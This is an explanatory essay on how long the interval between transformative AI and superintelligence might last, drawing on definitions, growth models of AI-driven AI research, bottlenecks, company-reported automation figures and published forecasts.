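# Technologies that could arrive between transformative AI and superintelligence, and how to prepare for them

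## What the interval is and why its ends are hard to fix

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. The interval is the time between the two. During it, AI systems could do most of the work of human researchers but would not yet outclass people at everything, and research of every kind might speed up. Technologies that now look remote could appear in quick succession, such as factories that build objects molecule by molecule, software that emulates a particular human brain, treatments that lengthen healthy life, and new weapons. People would have to cope with them using the laws, institutions and AI systems they had at the time.

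Whether anyone should plan for the interval depends heavily on how long it lasts. The extremes range from days, in which nobody builds anything, to decades that look much like ordinary history, only faster. Much of the disagreement about its length concerns facts, above all how quickly AI can improve AI, but a surprising amount comes from people choosing different events to mark its start and end.

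### Starting the clock

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a name for the AI developments with the largest possible impact. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it by its effect, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to allow for systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might qualify even if it could do little else.

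Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, found that most people underrated the size of the change the term refers to, taking it for something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular discussion. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

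An effect that large makes an awkward starting line, because it shows up late. Karnofsky therefore added a more detailed definition with three tests, any one of which is enough:

- AI could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
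- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drives the transition itself.

The wage test concerns only what AI can do, but the scientist test also depends on what happens afterwards, since nobody can credit a technology with a revolution until the revolution has happened. Karnofsky accepts that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other.

Definitions by capability are based on what AI can do, regardless of its effects. One common definition of human-level AI is AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Convergence Analysis, a research group, presents the definitions by effect alongside a graded scale from Google DeepMind, an AI company. On that scale, a "competent" general system outperforms at least half of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. DeepMind's researchers think rapid social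 change may begin at "competent", three grades below "superhuman".

A hypothetical timeline shows how these choices affect the interval. In year 0, AI can do everything that human scientists do. In year 3, it can do the jobs that earn half the world's wages. In year 5, it far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, which makes it superintelligent. Incomes, health and production don't change on the scale of the industrial revolution until year 10. People who agree about all these events can still disagree about the interval. It lasts five years if transformative AI starts with research ability, and two if it starts with the ability to do jobs that earn half the world's wages. If transformative AI starts with the effect on the world, superintelligence arrives five years before it and there is no interval.

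For planning, the useful starting point is when AI can do the work of most human researchers, even if it has not yet changed people's lives. Research would produce the other technologies, so a planner who waits for those changes will start too late.

### Stopping it

Earlier writers started from superintelligence, and for them the interval hardly existed. The statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) with the claim that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided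 that it stayed under control. On this view, every other advanced technology comes after superintelligence, so nobody needs a plan for the interval. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adopted the argument but changed the date, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He expected machines more intelligent than people "shortly" after machines equal to them. But he distinguished two ways of being more intelligent than people. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. Strong superhumanity is a difference in kind, since a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years might still produce no human insight. If weak superhumanity is enough to end the interval, it may end as soon as somebody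 runs a human-level system on faster hardware. If strong superhumanity is required, the interval ends later, but nobody can say how much later, since even Vinge found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the question its usual modern form. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom marked several points on the way up: human level; a "crossover", after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work; the point where a single system is as capable as all of human civilisation; and strong superintelligence. He put the speed of the climb into one equation:

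rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because success attracts money and then because the AI helps improve itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. So he thought the transition would probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years), though he could not rule out a slow one (decades or centuries).

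One of Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance, that a new human-level AI might read the whole internet and quickly become much better, now looks weak. *Superintelligence 6* objects that developers would have used such an easy source of improvement on the way to human level. They have in fact relied heavily on internet text for years, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 2028 the supply will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. The part of Bostrom's case that rests on AI improving AI is unaffected, because it does not depend on unread text.

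### Three explosions

"Explosion" now has three uses in this literature. They describe different processes, and the interval looks quite different depending on which of them occur.

An *intelligence explosion* is a sharp, AI-driven speed-up of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Chan and colleagues focus on the version that needs only better software, because a company can use an improved system for further research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

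A *technology explosion* is a large and sustained rise in the speed of technological progress in general. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think it could bring a century of progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI workers at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold and the efficiency of running it about tenfold. Extra effort brings diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries go first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the decade's end, or roughly a doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to cover slow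 experiments and scarce equipment, and still expect AI to exceed it.

An *industrial explosion* is very fast growth in physical production, which begins when AI and robots can build more factories, power plants and robots with little human labour.

Rapid advances in intelligence, technology and industry may not come in that order, although it is the obvious one, with smarter AI doing the research that produces the robots. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI never enters a self-sustaining loop of software improvement, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year for a decade after it matches the human total. That is a technology explosion without an intelligence explosion, and it could make the interval long and full of new technologies. Conversely, Chan and colleagues allow that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply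 chains for special materials and regulation take time. Superintelligence would then arrive before technology had changed much. Industry can also come before intelligence, since a boom in chip and power production would supply more computing and might restart AI progress that had stalled.

### Uneven ability

All the definitions so far treat AI as if it had a single level of capability. But Chan and colleagues think that systems could become superhuman in mathematics or in cyber work (breaking into computer systems and defending them) long before they become superhuman in general. This is because in mathematics and programming a model can make many attempts, quickly find out which ones worked, and train on the results, whereas in biology the results come from physical experiments, which are slower and more expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect AI to bring rapid gains in mathematics,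 computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in drug development and high-energy physics. Narrow systems already show that AI can advance much further in one field than in others. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that only predicts the structures of proteins, has predicted more than 200 million of them.

How uneven progress across abilities affects the interval depends on how we define its start. If the interval starts only when AI matches people in every ability, then by the time the weakest ability reaches human level, the others are far beyond it, and the system is superintelligent at once or soon after. A reader's comment under *Superintelligence 6* makes this point about a machine that already beats people on other resources and lacks only the quality of their thought. If the interval instead starts when AI can do research in a few important fields, unevenness lengthens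 it, because superintelligence arrives only after the slowest fields catch up.

The second way of counting is more useful to planners, because progress in a few fields is enough to produce a dangerous or valuable technology. But it gives the interval no single starting date. Preparations for cyber attacks may have to begin years before preparations for new drugs. The order of arrival also matters. Chan and colleagues worry that AI capable in biology could arrive before adequate safeguards against its misuse.

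### Superintelligence in an unchanged economy

AI might also advance from competent researcher to superintelligence before most of the economy, including hospitals, building sites and ministries, has changed much. Convergence Analysis distinguishes the date when someone builds transformative AI from the date when it has changed society, because companies and individuals take time to adopt a technology and change how they work. AI research, meanwhile, may be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over, because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and AI companies know their own work better than they know anyone else's.

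The extreme case is a "hard takeoff", which Vinge (2005) described in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* as a transition that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning. In his "soft takeoff", the transition takes years, and people might argue about when it began and ended. Bostrom suggested that something like a hard takeoff could happen if a single missing insight were holding AI back while everything else was ready. The first system with that insight might leap from below human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* replies that one insight could hardly be all that is missing, given how complex human intelligence is and how slowly and steadily AI had advanced over sixty years. Progress is no longer slow, since the best systems could complete AI research tasks lasting seconds in 2023, and Chan and colleagues report that they now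 complete tasks that take experts hours to days. Progress has still been mostly steady, though, which counts against a leap. A very short interval remains possible, but it would more likely come from very fast improvement than from a single jump.

### Late 2026, and three lengths to plan with

The evidence up to September 2026 leaves room for disagreement about whether the interval has begun. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's own figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not reached the level that would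 set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. AI has not yet brought a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But Muehlhauser has remarked that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it had still to happen, and someone could argue that the same is true of AI now. If the interval begins when AI can stand in for most human researchers, it has not begun, but current systems are close enough that a reasonable person could set the threshold at a point they have already passed.

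Because both ends of the interval are hard to fix, it helps to test a plan against three assumed lengths: a short interval of under one year, a medium one of about five years, and a long one of twenty years or more. These lengths are a convenience, and none of the writers above uses them. Bostrom's categories are less useful for planning because his moderate case runs from months to years, and advice that fits an interval of a few months can be useless for one of five years. A few months may leave time for one large training run, which can take three months or more, while five years may be enough to build a chip factory.

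To use the three lengths, a planner needs to estimate how likely each one is, which depends on how fast AI can improve itself and what might slow it down. The planner also needs to compare the interval with each technology's *lead time*, the time it takes to get from its present state to wide use. Some problems will be safe to leave for later and more capable AI to solve, which is called *deferral*. Others will need work in advance, including economic and institutional measures that take years to set up. Because nobody will announce that the interval has started, a plan also needs *trigger points*, measurable events agreed beforehand that set it in motion.

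## Calculating how long the interval could last

Suppose an AI company has a system that can do all the work of its human researchers. The company runs many copies of it to look for better software, such as more efficient training methods and better training data. It uses their findings to build a new system that is more capable or needs less computing power to run. The same computers can then run more or better AI researchers, which build the next system. The interval could last months if each cycle is faster than the last, or decades if each is slower.

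The first AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would be equivalent to 20 million researchers. They give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems.

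### When progress speeds up

Adding researchers speeds up progress, but ideas also get harder to find. Economists describe these two effects with two numbers, λ (lambda) and β (beta). Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. Each doubling of software quality divides the pace by 2^β if the workforce stays the same.

Chan and colleagues assume that the AI workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software, S (their own symbol is A), so that software twice as good supports twice as many researchers. Each doubling of S then multiplies the pace by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. If g is the growth rate of software, and g₀ is its value at the start, when S is 1, then:

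g = g₀ × S^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so the dividing line is r = 1.

The formula also gives the timing. Because S grows at the rate g, the pace itself grows at the rate (λ−β) × g, which means that 1/g falls by λ−β every year. For the pace to rise k-fold, 1/g has to fall from 1/g₀ to 1/(k × g₀), and that takes:

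time = (1 − 1/k) ÷ (g₀ × (λ−β))

This time never exceeds 1 ÷ (g₀ × (λ−β)), however large k is. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that software becomes infinitely good by a fixed date. Physical limits on computation rule this out, because they must eventually push r below 1.

### A worked example

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r from the history of three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues use their central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ−β is 0.39. Software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, so g₀ is about 0.154 a month. The formula then gives 0.9 ÷ (0.154 × 0.39), or 15 months, for a tenfold rise in pace. Chan and colleagues get 17 months because they add up nine separate doublings, each 76% as long as the one before, instead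 of letting the pace rise continuously. After those 15 to 17 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Other estimates of r are lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists the published values, including 0.83 for computer chess, and adds a new estimate of 1.07. The table below shows how the length of the interval changes with r when β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The last two columns give the length if superintelligence requires five or ten years of software progress at the starting pace.

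| r | Pace of progress | Interval if superintelligence is 5 years' progress away | Interval if it is 10 years' progress away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | tenfold after 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 1.39 | tenfold after 15 months | 16 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | tenfold after 2.4 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.05 | tenfold after 9.6 years | 4 years | 6.5 years |
| 1 | constant | 5 years | 10 years |
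| 0.95 | halved after 10.7 years | 6.4 years | 16.5 years |
| 0.8 | halved after 2.7 years | 15 years | 109 years |

Values of r just above and just below 1 give similar results at first. With an r of 0.95, progress gradually slows, but software still becomes about 2,000 times better in five years. With an r of 1.05, the pace eventually rises tenfold, but only after software has improved by a factor of about 10²⁰, and software would probably hit a limit long before that. In this middle range, the length of the interval depends as much on the distance to superintelligence as on r. At 1.2 and above, the distance hardly matters, because most of the progress happens in the last few months. Nobody knows the distance, so the calculation is most informative when r is high.

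The timing depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, so knowing r is not enough to calculate it. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli, like most economists, assumes that λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate one another's work. Keeping r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the wait for a tenfold increase in pace from 15 months to 21. However, doubling the starting pace halves the wait, and a workforce that jumped from thousands to millions might start much faster than today's pace, which the example assumes.

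### What could slow the loop

Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. But finding ideas is only part of research, and any of the other parts could slow it down.

The most disputed of these is *computing power for experiments*. AI researchers need computers both to run on and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of researchers grows a hundredfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher gets a hundredth as much computing power. This may not matter if researchers can replace experiments with more careful thought.

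*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is close to 0 when the two are useful only in combination and high when one can easily replace the other. In the paper's main model, research labour easily replaces computing power, and an intelligence explosion could go ahead on existing chips. In its second model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and the elasticity is about 0, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms would not help in that case, because they reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the large training runs by the same proportion.

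The choice between the two models depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs, and they may get better at it. But some improvements only help much at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power and small gains with little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms have improved so much that the available computers can't take advantage of them, and capability stops rising until somebody builds more computers.

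Companies would probably buy more chips as more capable AI earned them more money, so the loop could accelerate through spending even if software alone could not sustain it. That spending has limits, including electricity supply and local opposition. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

*Tasks that resist automation* could also slow progress. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only ten times faster. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) modeled this problem for both software and chips. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, an intelligence explosion is still possible if automation spreads fast enough in both. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will be automated last.

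Tadepalli addresses the same problem by splitting r in two. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Progress therefore speeds up only if the returns on both are above 1.

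Tadepalli estimates capability using the *time horizon* measured by METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, and that the return on capability is 3.45. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown barely faster than the number of researchers working on it. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only reflect how far the published evidence disagrees. With an r of 1.07, the formula behind the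 table gives an interval of about five and a half years if superintelligence is ten years' progress away.

This result makes tasks that are hard to automate look less worrying than a slow fall in the cost of running AI. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. It also assumes that people always do some of the work, so it doesn't apply to fully automated research.

A shortage of *data* could slow some abilities much more than others. The shortage of new internet text should hold back AI research less than most fields, because AI agents can quickly test their own changes to a training method. They may also be able to write practice tasks for training newer models. By contrast, developers can probably benefit only once from filtering the existing text more carefully.

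*Parallel work* can also speed up progress only so much. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they will not manage it in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each change before they can plan the next. The standard formula leaves out this limit, so in it enough researchers can produce any pace of progress.

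Trammell adds a ceiling on how many researchers can do useful work at once, and assumes that better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise it over time. If the ceiling rises as fast as the workforce, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises more slowly still, automation may bring a higher but steady growth rate. AI researchers might begin with a high ceiling, since copies of one model start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and results without training. But copies also tend to share blind spots, so the number of useful ideas may grow much more slowly than the number of copies. Nobody has measured the ceiling yet. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the point at which extra agents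 stop helping.

Finally, *training runs take time*. In the worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, so several doublings would have to happen during a single three-month run. Companies can partly avoid this by improving a finished model without training a new one, or by speeding up training. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either can help.

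### Why generation time matters

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the *generation time*, the time it takes to go round the loop once, matters more than any of the economic models suggest. Those models treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny advance immediately makes the researchers better at finding the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that real improvements come in steps, because a better system cannot help with research until somebody has built it.

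In the continuous model, any r above 1 leads to a *singularity*, a date by which capability would become infinite. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1+λ−β, but the threshold is 1 for both.) Suppose instead that every generation takes three months. Only four generations fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so capability at the end of the year is finite however large the gains are. A singularity needs infinitely many generations in a finite time, so generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. If the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter, and so on, they all fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

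Ord uses two examples to show that the size of each gain has little effect on whether a singularity occurs. In the first, each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A, so A soon becomes enormous, but generation time shrinks slightly too slowly for a singularity. In the second, a singularity occurs even though the gains get smaller each time, because generation time shrinks just fast enough.

In practice, generation time can't fall below some minimum. Some improvements need new chip-making machines, which take decades to develop, and others need a new training run, which takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord doubts that it could keep improving this way for long while its underlying model stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks progress is more likely to go through four phases. At first, it grows exponentially at the speed of human research.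 Then it accelerates as automation shortens each generation. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again but much faster, and eventually it levels off.

The minimum generation time also sets a minimum length for the interval. If superintelligence is ten generations away and each takes at least a month, the interval lasts at least ten months, regardless of r. This is a strong reason to doubt a transition lasting hours or days, but much weaker evidence against an interval of under a year, because superintelligence doesn't require infinite capability. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

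### What companies and outsiders have measured

Nearly all the figures on AI's current share of AI research come from the companies themselves, including Anthropic's figures of over 80% for code and 26% for research and development work. To measure automation, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

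These numbers reflect heavy use of AI at the companies, but they don't measure how much it speeds up research. An engineer who merges eight times as much code doesn't necessarily make eight times as many discoveries. There is less evidence on speed, and most of it is people's estimates of their own gains. Anthropic's staff put their gain from the company's Claude Mythos Preview model at about 4 times, while technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at between 1.4 and 2 times. These estimates may be too high. In a 2025 study of experienced programmers, Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made them less productive, though the tools have improved a great deal since then.

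METR's time horizon, an outside measurement, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. But it covers only the kinds of task in METR's tests, and as Ord points out, even an infinite horizon would mean only that a model did those tasks with perfect reliability.

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to check whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that AI progress would accelerate even if companies added no more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, and the resources spent on improving them have grown at about the same rate, so the researchers took the return on research to be about 1. A 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points to the index, so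 each extra point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the loop to sustain itself.

The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 Anthropic model, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI sped up programming at all. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, and faster staff don't speed up the part of research that depends on computing power.

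Still, 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to have a larger effect than the last. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. The calculation suggests that the loop was not self-sustaining on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but it is too rough to show how close the newest systems are to making it so. The most useful missing figures are how fast algorithms now improve inside the companies and how the companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such data.

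### How the calculation can mislead

A result such as "15 months" is much more precise than the evidence justifies. Of Ho and Whitfill's three estimates of r, only the one for language models has a 90% range entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21. The range for one of the others extends down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which gives the wrong answer if important work happened in a neighbouring field that grew at a different rate. They also measured how cheaply developers can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply a company can run one.

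Some of the errors have a known direction. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they probably attribute to software some gains that came from more chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips were fixed. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would raise r. They also treat better researchers as if they were more researchers. Tadepalli objects that on this logic some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a few brilliant AI researchers can do what no number of mediocre ones can, progress could be faster than the formula implies.

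Treating r as constant is a bigger problem, because a short burst of progress can look like the start of an explosion. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves, and then progress stalls until AI can improve the other one. Some algorithms are also near their limits. One that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient. Economists have checked the standard model against growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Ord's analysis leads to a similar warning, since on a more general model no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out a coming singularity.

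Progress in software can speed up without everything else speeding up, and overlooking this is the most serious mistake. The loop depends on AI getting better at improving algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen while its other abilities improve slowly. The shortest times in the table are therefore best read as estimates of how soon AI could far exceed people at AI research and similar work. Superintelligence also requires AI to far exceed people in the fields where it improves more slowly, so the interval could last well beyond that point.

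## Choosing which lengths to plan for

The calculations are consistent with an interval of a few months to several decades, so a planner has to decide how much weight to give each length. Most published forecasts help only a little because they just give a date for the arrival of human-level AI. A few people have forecast the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, but their answers are hard to compare because they measure it between different events.

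### Forecasts of the gap

The best-known forecast comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supports the scenario, estimates the time from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the programming part of AI research at least as well as a company's best engineer, and much faster.

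Kokotajlo and Lifland first guessed how long each later step would take human researchers without help from AI or extra chips. They allowed about 4 years to reach an AI that matches the best human researcher, 19 more to reach one vastly better at research than any human, and 95 more to reach superintelligence. Then they added the AI's help, which they expected to multiply the pace of software progress by 5 at the start and by 2,000 at the end. On these assumptions, more than a century of human work takes about one year. Their 80% ranges were very wide, running from 2.4 years to a million for the last step done by people alone, and from three months after the superhuman coder to some time after 2100 for the arrival of superintelligence.

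The group has since moved towards a longer gap. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, focuses on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the older calculation, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model, with middling assumptions, better taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, and doublings get faster in only 38% of the simulations. Eli Lifland, who worked on both, put the chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. His odds are higher than the model's 26% and 43% because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip production and the wider economy. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded some months before its August release, he gave a median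 of two years and an 80th percentile of about ten.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) then lowered the probability they gave to very short gaps, because their model had left out the time it takes to retrain an AI system after each improvement. They also said explicitly for the first time that their forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who expects governments or companies to slow AI down would need to add that delay separately.

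Subtracting one median forecast date from another can give a badly wrong estimate of the gap between them. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AI that matches the top experts at nearly everything were about three years apart, yet his median for the gap between them was 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose that AI researchers arrive in 1, 2 or 9 years, each equally likely, and that superintelligence takes another 1, 2 or 9 years, again equally likely. The median wait for AI researchers is 2 years, and so is the median gap. But the nine possible totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median wait for superintelligence is 10 years. Subtracting the medians therefore gives a gap of 8 years instead of 2.

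In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, gives odds for the lengths of two gaps. Both start with AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within one year, a 50% chance within four years and a 75% chance within ten. He expects a longer wait for an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in a year if given its own laboratories and factories. His odds for that are 25% within two years, 50% within ten and 75% within 50.

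On Metaculus, a website where anyone can register a forecast, casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked how many months would pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. "Weak AGI" is a low bar, a single system that passes a short list of tests. The median forecast was 42 months in November 2024 (283 forecasters), 30 months in July 2025 (320 forecasters) and 33 months in October 2025 (332 forecasters). In July, the middle half of the forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years. An older Metaculus question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a superintelligent "oracle", an easier target because it only has to answer questions. Its median was 19 months in February 2025 (233 forecasters) and 22 months in October 2025, about a year shorter than the October median for casens's question.

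In 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed a larger and more expert sample. The 738 respondents had all published at leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts asked some of them to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

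The table below sorts these forecasts into the three planning lengths, with dividing lines at one year and ten years. Ten years is the upper line because it is double the five-year case and half the twenty-year case. Where a forecaster gave no figure for one year or ten years, the table takes it from a lognormal curve drawn through the figures they did give.

| Forecast | Under 1 year | 1 to 10 years | Over 10 years |
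|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, from AI Futures Project and AXRP | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Astral Codex Ten, smarter than top geniuses | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Astral Codex Ten, a century's progress in a year | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 5% | 31% | 64% |

Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. Alexander's two rows have the same starting point, but the chance of a gap of more than ten years is twice as high with the harder endpoint. The Lifland and Metaculus forecasts start before AI can substitute for most human researchers, so they should overstate the interval. The AI Impacts survey should understate it, because it starts only when machines beat people at everything. Its respondents still expected by far the longest gap, so their disagreement with the other forecasters is not just about definitions.

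The agreement among the first, second and fourth rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, and Metaculus forecasters read the same arguments as everyone else. The survey's answers also seem inconsistent. AI Futures Project points out that in the 2023 edition, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of all occupations, although the first would seem to imply that the second is possible. People who have studied the subject for years also revise their forecasts a lot. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's median date for AI that matches the top experts as 2060 in 2021, 2031 in April 2025 and 2035 by the end of 2025.

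### Jump, climb or slow spread

The forecasts can't settle which lengths to plan for, so it helps to look at the reasoning behind them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, expects the interval to be too short to matter. He gave his reasons in a debate with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

Yudkowsky argues that an AI with 95% of the technology needed to transform the world may have less than 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's design, but they have made no progress toward spaceflight. Our ancestors' brains evolved to chip stone tools and outwit other people, but brains like theirs can also build nuclear power stations. So a small change in design can add a huge range of abilities at once, and AI developers could stumble on one.

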